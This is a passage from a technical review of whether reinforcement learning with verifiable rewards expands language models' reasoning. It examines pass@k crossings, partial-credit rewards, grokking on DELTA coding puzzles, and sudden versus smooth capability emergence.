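Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric counts an answer only if the chain of thought (CoT) is also correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each solution several times because there were too many to read by hand.

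The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter score the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The effect was weaker on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

These results depend on the judge, whose mistakes could favor either model. If it approves flawed reasoning, the base model gets credit for some of its guesses. If it rejects valid reasoning that is badly laid out, it probably penalizes the base model more. Wen and colleagues combined the repeated verdicts in three ways, from requiring one approval to requiring unanimous approval, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

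Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading the correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The AIME check covered very few problems and used a smaller model, so it doesn't contradict the result for the 32-billion-parameter model. But guessing is a poor explanation for the crossings on code, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

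Wen and colleagues also tracked the reasoning during training. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning started to rise in the first steps and kept rising steadily, so by this measure reasoning improved gradually. The reward depended only on the final answer, but it can still favor good reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with probability β, and a share v of the model's solutions are valid. The expected reward of a valid solution then exceeds the average by

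(1 − v)(α − β)

This is positive whenever valid reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, so training on average makes valid solutions more likely.

### Cut-off answers and sampling noise

Some of the crossings may not be real. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (September 2026), Yang points out that evaluators usually judge crossings by eye. Estimates of pass@k at neighboring values of k reuse the same answers, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Separate error bars at each k therefore can't establish that two curves cross.

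Yang's method tests the base and trained models on the same problems and subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's at each k. It then calculates a band that should contain the whole true difference curve 95% of the time. The method counts the two models' pass@k curves as crossing only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

Yang first applied this test to nine public models, using 1,000 problems and limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model passed, and only narrowly; it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, and all four still appeared to cross, between k = 25 and k = 74, but for three the test could not rule out chance.

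Failing this test is weak evidence against a crossing, because the test often misses losses this small. Yang estimated that it would detect one model's loss at large k only 21% of the time. Adding problems improves detection much more than adding attempts per problem. In another case, under a stricter threshold, the test would detect the loss 88% of the time with about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% with the same number spread over 1,000 problems.

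The token limit matters too, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less disciplined answers, so a low limit can hurt them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR, with three limits:

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
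| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparent crossing, could be chance |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Crossing passes the test |

The low token limit hid a crossing here, but it can also make a trained model look worse. On code problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and another trained model ran out of tokens more often than their base model and scored below it at every k up to 64. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found a similar problem when two models each answered a set of physics questions eight times. In two thirds of the cases where only one model solved a question, the other had left at least one of its eight answers unfinished.

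For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed those that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and sampled 128 answers per problem with a limit of 32,000 tokens. One of the four models tested was ProRL, whose developers argued in 2025 that longer training on more varied tasks expands what a model can solve.

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing passes the test |
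|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL first fell behind the base model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts, so prolonged training didn't keep it ahead on these problems. The test covers only maths, though, and ProRL's training was broader. ProRL never solved 33 problems that the base model solved at least once, but it solved 11 that the base model missed in all 128 attempts.

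### Why rare solutions disappear

In Yang's test, training had opposite effects on two AIME problems that started out equally hard. The base model solved each of them 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

On the 33 problems that each of the two smaller models lost, more than 99% of answers finished normally, so token limits don't explain the failures. More than half of the answers to a typical lost problem were the same wrong number, compared with about a third on problems of similar difficulty that the models still solved. In an earlier run, ProRL lost 22 problems and still hadn't solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

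Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces such losses to the small number of answers that training uses. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the model answers each problem several times, often eight, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average and the problem gives almost no direct signal. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer. Zhou tests for the outcome we would expect from this account but does not track the loss of rare solutions step by step during training.

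The proposed fix is to draw eight answers from the base model and, if all of them fail, replace the reward for that problem with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. On Omni-MATH, with the same base model that Yue and colleagues used, the average results of three runs were:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with Zhou's fix | 29.0% | 73.0% |

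Zhou also reports that the fix cut the number of lost "boundary" problems (those with a base pass rate between about 0.2% and 10%) from 654 to 91. These counts are hard to interpret because the appendix gives only 201 lost problems in total for ordinary GRPO, so the pass@256 scores are better evidence.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to training that continues too long. One success in eight attempts at a problem suggests a pass rate of 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't help the model solve anything new within 256 attempts. The estimate is rough, since a single success may be luck, but the explanation fits Yue and colleagues' results, in which most of the pass@1 gain came early and most of the pass@256 loss came later.

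Other training methods can avoid the loss. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and raised pass@k above the base model's in most of its experiments, even at very large k. In a controlled comparison, Yang trained four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a fifth by imitating reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096, though only one of these crossings passed the strict test. The imitation-trained version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

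### Where the trained model stays ahead

The clearest case of wider coverage comes from program specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write these specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They fine-tuned the model on 19,500 examples and then applied reinforcement learning.

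With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of 300 test problems, and the final model, trained further with reinforcement learning, solved 96.3%. The final model solved all but one of the problems the fine-tuned model solved, plus 33 others. With only eight attempts, it solved 88.2%. The comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to a model already fine-tuned on the task, not to the base model.

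Coverage may have grown because the reward gave partial credit. A specification earned some credit for passing early checks, such as compiling, even if it failed a later one. In 37% of the groups of specifications, none passed every check. Partial credit still separated better specifications from worse ones in 88% of these groups, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would have provided no signal in any of them.

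AI judges helped decide which specifications passed, both in training and in the test, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy the judges. When experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications, they confirmed 90. Pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a benchmark that scores specifications against expert-written ones, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

Evidence from other tasks is more limited. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts may be too few for this comparison, since base models in the maths experiments often needed more to catch up. Wen and colleagues report that AceReason's developers found gains on their own benchmarks at k up to 1,024. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts and found that trained models had a large lead up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrowed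 toward 256. It attributes this to training mostly making facts the model already knew easier to retrieve.

### What counts as a new ability

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between efficiency and expansion. Training improves efficiency if the trained model more often solves a problem that the base model can already solve. It expands capability if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts.

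Pass@k can refute a claim that reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems, since one valid solution from the base model is enough, but it can't prove the claim, because no number of failures shows that a pass rate is zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* adds that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so asking whether the base model can solve a problem makes sense only for a limited number of attempts. In practice, a pass rate can be exactly zero, because many evaluators, including Yue and colleagues, exclude the least likely tokens at each step. Whether the model can reach a solution then depends partly on the cutoff they choose.

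A high pass@256 also doesn't make the base model as useful as the trained one. Someone who can't check 256 answers gains little from knowing that one of them is probably right.

On the maths benchmarks that Yue and colleagues tested, the base models could already solve nearly all the same problems when given more attempts, so the apparent gain in new reasoning disappears. The gain on program specifications persists up to 256 attempts, though only in comparison with a fine-tuned model. A stronger test would begin with problems that the starting model never solves, as the DELTA experiment on coding puzzles does.

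## Coding puzzles that went from no solutions to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small model on coding puzzles it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For hundreds of training steps it almost never succeeded, and then its pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They present this as evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. The pass rate may really have jumped, or it may have been growing unseen before then.

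### Robots with colored tape

The puzzles come from DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems. They are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with a programming syntax. A program consists mainly of *pullers*, which remove the color at the front of the tape and route the robot by that color, and *painters*, which add a color to the end. Both the syntax and the puzzles are new, so the model can't have memorized solutions.

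The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS. In each puzzle, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue followed by three reds), and reject it otherwise. The experiment used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that had already been trained to follow instructions.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all. Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

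| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Per-test pass rate | Rose for about 100 steps, then leveled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test |
| Per-test pass rate first, then all-or-nothing | About 450 steps below 1%, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The all-or-nothing reward fails because GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle when all 16 programs fail and get the same reward. Partial credit gives the failed programs different rewards, so GRPO can learn from them.

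Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and sudden rise when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and when they trained the Qwen model on other puzzles. But the two-stage recipe failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where the factory must put colors at the front of the tape. The per-test pass rate rose a little and leveled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

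Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, although here, unlike in the original cases, the score on the training puzzles was itself flat.

### What the plateau could hide

Before training, the model failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles. With an average pass rate of 0.023%, it would fail every attempt about 5% of the time, so the true average was probably lower, though not necessarily zero. The model could have had a pass rate of about 2% on a single puzzle and still failed all 128 attempts at it.

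The training runs give a much finer measure of the pass rate. The model writes 76,800 programs in 100 steps, so if none passed, the average pass rate would probably be below 0.004%. It wrote about 346,000 programs during the 450-step plateau. If one in 1,000 was correct, a 50-step stretch would contain about 38 correct programs, enough to estimate the log pass rate and see whether it was rising.

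Sun and colleagues do not report the log pass rate during the plateau, only that the pass rate stayed below 1%, which is compatible with a hundredfold rise from 0.01%. Whether the DELTA jump vanishes under a smooth metric is therefore untested, although the developers' training logs could probably be used to test it.

The per-test pass rate improved in the first 100 steps, well before full solutions became common, so the model was learning something while its strict score looked flat. But this does not settle the question, because a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is the right answer. The results on PREPEND also show that a rising partial score does not always lead to full solutions.

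### A toy model of the plateau

A simple equation shows how a plateau and a jump can arise without any change of mechanism. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation in a study of how faulty tests affect reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, where the tests are perfect and an answer is either right or wrong, the pass rate p is an S-shaped function of a single parameter z.

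Two effects determine how fast p grows. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is very little when p is near 0 or 1. Training pushes z upward at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), because successes are rare at low p, though dividing by the group's standard deviation partly makes up for this. Multiplying the two, and choosing a convenient unit of time, gives

dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5

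The time needed to go from p₀ to p₁ is then

2[φ(p₁) − φ(p₀)], where φ(p) = (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p))

As an illustration, here is a run that starts at a pass rate of 0.01%:

| Pass rate rises | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From 0.01% to 0.1% | 137 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 43 |
| From 1% to 10% | 14 |
| From 10% to 90% | 11 |
| From 90% to 99% | 14 |

The pass rate takes 180 time units to reach 1% and only 39 more to reach 99%. On an ordinary graph, this would look like a long plateau followed by a jump, even though the same equation holds throughout and the model is learning the whole time.

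The curve also bends upward on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase takes about a third as long as the one before. An accelerating log pass rate in the DELTA logs would therefore not be evidence of a new mechanism. Plotting 1/√p would be a better check, because in the toy model it falls in almost a straight line during the plateau. A sudden drop in that line would be hard to explain by gradual reinforcement alone.

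The toy model treats training as continuous, but real training depends on occasional successful samples. At a pass rate of 0.01%, a group of 16 programs contains no success 99.8% of the time, and the average push on z is about 26 times weaker than the equation implies. With realistic groups, the plateau would be even longer relative to the rise. The model also covers only a single puzzle. The HAS puzzles all need similar programs, so learning to solve one may help with the others and make the rise steeper.

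The equation also doesn't explain how p first rises above zero. If p is exactly zero, it stays there, and Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot reliably take a model beyond what it can already do. In DELTA, partial credit for programs that pass only some tests gets around this. The toy model can describe the plateau after that warm-up, but not the warm-up itself.

### Easier problems that prepare harder ones

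*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed theory, in which training on easier problems improves a skill that harder ones also need. The paper studies a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that must apply L operations in the right order. It can already carry out each operation but must learn which one comes next. It is rewarded only for the final answer, and the expected reward is approximately Δ^L, apart from a small chance of guessing right. Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one.

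If Δ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 on a 35-step problem, the expected reward rises from 0.04% to 2.5%, which would still look like failure on most graphs. A further rise to 0.98 brings it to 49%. Shorter problems keep improving Δ during the plateau, even after the model has nearly mastered them.

Huang and colleagues prove that when the next level of difficulty is much harder than the last, a model takes far longer to go from mastering the easier level to reaching a 1% reward on the harder one than to go from 1% to 99%. When the levels are closer in difficulty, learning on them overlaps and the plateau before 1% shrinks.

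They tested this by training Qwen models to multiply whole numbers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the task when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but when trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When they trained it on every length from three to nine digits, it learned them in order of difficulty. With larger gaps between lengths, its score on the hardest problems stayed at zero until training ended. This result confirms the predicted plateau but not the jump that should eventually follow it.

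The theory shows that a smooth measure can rise throughout a plateau, but it covers only problems that differ in length. DELTA's puzzles may also require ideas that a model doesn't learn from easier puzzles.

### Whether the model found a new strategy

Even if the log pass rate rose gradually, the trained model might be using a method that the original model lacked. The programs the models wrote are one source of evidence about this. Sun and colleagues publish two answers to the same puzzle, one from before training and one from after. The puzzle asks for a factory that accepts tapes containing BRRR.

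Before training, the model's plan was already to build a *finite-state machine*, a program that tracks how much of the pattern has appeared. But its program rejected the robot at the first color that broke the pattern, so it could accept only tapes that began with BRRR. It also left out the keyword that the syntax requires for each puller. After training, the basic plan was the same, but the program restarted its search for the pattern after a mismatch and skipped yellow and green tape.

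These two answers suggest that the model repaired a familiar method rather than inventing one, though two examples can't show what it usually did. They also suggest why partial credit might stall. If its syntax were corrected, the first program would give the right answer for every tape that lacks the pattern, so it might score well without the crucial ability to start again.

To shorten the plateau, Sun and colleagues saved correct programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden rise then came earlier. This method works only if the model has already written some correct programs during the plateau, so the delay must be partly due to how rarely it did so, as in the toy model.

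Training on related puzzles could also take the place of the partial-credit warm-up. The model first learned three basic families and then one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles when the intermediate family required the factory to recognize repeating color patterns. It made little further progress on HAS when the factory instead had to read the colors as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The missing ability therefore seems to include pattern-matching skills that the model could learn separately.

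Success on new kinds of problem would be better evidence of a general method. The HAS test puzzles are new, but they ask for the same kind of program as the training puzzles. Sun and colleagues tested transfer more thoroughly with BouncingSim, in which the model writes programs to predict where bouncing objects will be at a given time. They trained on six basic families with an all-or-nothing reward, and the training pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model then scored as follows:

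| Test problems | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
| Unfamiliar dynamics, such as perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

The results on combinations are the strongest sign of a reusable method, because the model had scored near zero on them before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combination is easier in code, since a program can combine modules without a new line of reasoning. In a blog post about the work, Sun, Cao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

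Transfer shows that what the model learned is general, but a method learned gradually could transfer just as well. To test whether the learning was sudden, researchers could sort the HAS programs from each checkpoint by method and count how many start again after a mismatch. They could also measure the probability that earlier checkpoints assign to the trained model's correct programs, which would work even where sampling finds no successes. An abrupt change in both, at the same step as the rise in the pass rate, would be good evidence of a real change of strategy.

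### Partial credit on ordinary coding problems

DELTA might suggest that partial credit is a generally useful reward for code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with all-or-nothing reward on problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They trained three models for 768 steps each, and trained one of them with a second algorithm, RLOO, as well as GRPO. These are the average scores on the two test sets:

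| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, per-test | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, per-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first from per-test reward than from all-or-nothing reward, but the advantage disappeared. It solved nearly the same training problems with either reward, with different outcomes on only 97 of 3,521. Li and colleagues then tried DELTA's recipe, giving per-test reward for the first 256 steps and all-or-nothing reward after that. The model finished with a pass@1 of 40.6% and a pass@16 of 57.8%, nearly identical to its scores with all-or-nothing reward throughout.

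Of the groups in which the reward varied, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, so a lack of partial scores was not the problem. Li and colleagues argue that the per-test pass rate is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. In one problem, the program must calculate, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers became too large. A program closer to a workable solution passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit favors the first program, even though that program would need a different method to pass the remaining tests.

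To see how common this is, they took 392 problems that none of the model's group of 16 programs fully solved. An AI judge sorted the failed programs into those that needed small repairs and those that used an unhelpful approach. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 had an unhelpful program that outscored every repairable one. On 225 of the 392 problems, training would make at least one unhelpful program more likely and at least one repairable program less likely.

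Li and colleagues also measured how one training update on each group would change the probability of a known correct solution. The average effect was close to zero because the updates from different programs tended to cancel. This test can't detect progress toward other correct solutions, and the judge may have mislabeled some programs, but both results are consistent with the lack of improvement in the final scores.

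The findings are compatible with DELTA. In HAS, all-or-nothing reward gave almost no signal on any puzzle, and every puzzle required much the same method. In the ordinary coding sets, the models could already solve many problems, so all-or-nothing reward gave a useful signal from the start. Partial credit seems most useful when models produce almost no full solutions and improving the partial score happens to lead toward them.

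### From never solved to solved

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for sudden progress on individual maths problems. They count a problem as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct, so the jump from unsolved to solved depends on a threshold of one correct attempt.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. They then went back to the step with the most newly solved problems and continued training from it twice, changing only the random sampling. With 64 attempts per problem, they counted changes in both directions, averaging over three runs:

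| Continuation | Unsolved to solved | Solved to unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 116 |
| Second | 118 | 103 |

Nearly as many problems were lost as gained. Random sampling could produce much of this movement. A problem with a constant pass rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so it would change status between two evaluations about half the time without any learning. But on a separate set of hard problems, gains outnumbered losses by 12 to 5 in the first continuation and 8 to 5 in the second, which may reflect some real progress.

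Zhu and colleagues also looked for signs that a problem was about to be solved. When the model failed a problem it would soon solve, it tended to be more uncertain about its next token in the first fifth of its answer than when it failed a problem that stayed unsolved. In a small test on code, a similar measure distinguished the two groups only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.61 where chance is 0.5. The signal might simply identify problems the model could already solve, but too rarely to detect.

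They used the signal to change how GRPO handles groups in which every answer fails, penalizing answers more if their uncertainty was concentrated near the start. Pass@256 rose from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024 (three more problems out of 30) and from 47% to 53% on AIME 2025 (two more out of 30). Results with a Llama model were mixed, including a fall from 20% to 13% on AIME 2025.

Better scores show that the method can help, but they don't show that problems become solvable suddenly. Showing this would require estimating each problem's pass rate before its first recorded success, with many more than 64 attempts. Zhu and colleagues don't report such estimates, so the jumps on individual problems remain untested.

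## Jumps that remain in continuous measures

The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from small models, because researchers can train hundreds of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* compares models that differ only in their *random seed*, a number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training data. On some tasks, these models split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, and the split remains when a continuous score replaces exact match.

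### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

In the main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, using a different seed for each model. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

Every model failed at the smallest sizes. At larger sizes, some seeds did well while others stayed close to zero. As the models grew, the share of successful seeds and their average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score across all seeds jumped from low to high.

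A made-up example shows how this can look like a jump with scale. Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one scores 0:

| Model | Seeds that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0 |
| 3 | 45% | 40.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model per size, as most scaling studies do, has about a 65% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90%, at a size that depends on luck. About a third of the time, the score will rise and then fall back to zero at a larger size. Averaging a few seeds helps only partly, because with three seeds per size the average can only be 0, 30, 60 or 90%, so it still moves in large steps.

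The jump is real for an individual model, which either can or can't add 40-digit numbers reliably. But the chance that training produces a successful model may grow smoothly. A forecaster would have to predict that chance, and one run per size gives very little information about it.

Some jumps remain even when all the seeds are considered. Successful models first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. (An attention head determines how much the model draws on each earlier token.) The first successful models already did well, with no intermediate stage in which all the seeds did slightly better. On a second task, counting from one number up to another, one-layer networks of any width failed on sequences longer than those in training but were nearly perfect on shorter ones. These thresholds look like a minimum size for the task. They can be well below the size at which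 most seeds succeed, where a study with one seed per size would probably place the jump.

### The largest loss on any token

Exact match could exaggerate such a split, because errors compound over 40 digits. The researchers therefore also scored each answer by its worst token:

error = average over problems of maxᵢ [−ln P(tokenᵢ | the correct tokens before it)]

This score is continuous, and errors on separate digits do not multiply. If a model gives each correct digit of a 40-digit answer a probability of 0.9, it gets the whole answer right 1.5% of the time. At 0.99 per digit, it gets the whole answer right 67% of the time, but the largest per-digit loss falls only from 0.11 to 0.01. If compounding were the whole explanation, the two groups should lie close together under this score.

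On addition, the successful and failed models remained in separate groups whether the researchers used the largest loss or the lowest token probability. By the standard used for the other cases, the jump in 40-digit addition remains for individual models. On counting, the failed models were more spread out, so the two groups were less clearly separated.

The score puts all its weight on one token per answer. The researchers chose it because wrong tokens are rare, and an average over the whole answer would hide them. This is reasonable for addition, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but the split could be much smaller in ordinary average loss.

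Two further experiments were closer to language modeling. In the first, the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model to random values, then continued training the model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some models scored near zero and others at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Across the runs, the log loss on MMLU also fell into separate groups, while the training loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

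A model that scores near zero on a four-option test isn't giving valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between models that relearned the answer format and models that didn't, so it is weak evidence about reasoning. Du and colleagues' finding that MMLU performance starts to rise at a particular loss is more relevant.

In the second experiment, models had to turn statements into questions, which in English means moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. With three layers, most models scored around 70% and followed no rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead. This split also remained under log loss.

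### Leaps between neighboring checkpoints

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* follows individual Pythia models through training, with sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. The tasks were simple: finishing the second copy of a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, and continuing a numbered list. The hardest was *indirect object identification*, in which a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, and the model must predict that Mary receives it.

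In each case, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. The timing varied by seed. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average and more reliably. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, but some smaller ones never did.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the checkpoint just after each leap with the one just before it. Every attention head has an *attention pattern*, which records how much each token draws on each earlier one. The test had four steps:

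1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record the attention patterns.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's pattern with the later version.
3. Repeat this for every head, and keep the 16 whose replacement most raises the probability of the correct token.
4. Replace the patterns of all 16 heads together.

This restored most of the missing ability. On string copying, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy, and the task requires both. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already use the right information once its heads attended to it.

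The test shows that attention patterns matter, but its design favors a strong result. The researchers chose the heads using the same prompt they used to measure the improvement, and a pattern that points to "Mary" already supplies much of the answer. The important heads also varied between prompts. In the 410-million-parameter models, two string-copying prompts shared on average about 6 of their top 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

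### How sudden the leaps are

The paper reports the Pythia results as probabilities, not log probabilities. This is a serious gap, because steady growth in log probability can look like a jump when probability is plotted on a linear scale. The reported results therefore don't show whether the Pythia jumps would remain on a logarithmic scale.

The checkpoints are also widely spaced, at 1,000 steps apart after the earliest stage of training, so an improvement spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the paper that released most of these models, gives a batch size of about 2 million tokens, which makes the gap about 2 billion tokens. In a smaller experiment, the attention researchers measured more finely by training 160-million-parameter models themselves and testing them every ten steps.

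Each of the main results also comes from a single prompt. The researchers studied prompts one at a time because they found that performance on different prompts for the same task jumps at different times. Average performance over many prompts would rise more gradually.

Their artificial tasks provide some of the missing evidence, because the loss itself, a negative log probability, falls suddenly. In one task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 bits and produces 16 new ones, each determined by whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. The loss on an output bit stays flat and then drops sharply. In the case they examined closely, two attention heads began focusing on the right input bits at the same moment. When the researchers pushed the attention patterns toward the right bits from the start, the plateau disappeared. On a harder version with eight input bits per output,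 ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with this help succeeded in under 1,000.

This task almost guarantees a plateau, however. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict whether the sum is odd or even, so a partly correct attention pattern doesn't improve the model's predictions, whereas in many language tasks it can.

*Induction heads* are better evidence from language itself. They complete repeated sequences by finding what followed the same token earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that they form between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the model's loss at the 500th token of a text abruptly falls further below its loss at the 50th. This difference is a logarithmic measure averaged over many texts, so neither a threshold nor an unusual prompt explains the change. The survey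 adds that in controlled experiments, many heads developed this behavior gradually and only their combined effect was sharp.

A sudden change can also be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the number of training updates before induction heads appear with the formula

U = e^α · B^β · C^γ

where B is the batch size, C is the length of the text the model reads at once, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The average fitted values of β and γ are −0.47 and −0.59, so doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the text length cuts it by about a third. The formula accounts for about 97% of the variation in timing.

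### Smooth averages made of jumps

If models learn many things suddenly, their overall loss might still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then after n skills the loss is approximately

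L = L∞ + A · n^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss once every skill is learned and A is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows the familiar power law.

With α = 1, for example, the share of text that still needs an unlearned skill falls like this:

| Skills learned | Text that needs an unlearned skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
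| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

The 100th skill matters for only about 0.006% of the text. When the model learns it, the loss on that text drops all at once, but the average loss hardly changes. A smooth average can therefore hide jumps in individual skills.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. They trained networks on 500 artificial subtasks, which again involved deciding whether sums of bits were odd or even. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, but their overall loss fell smoothly.

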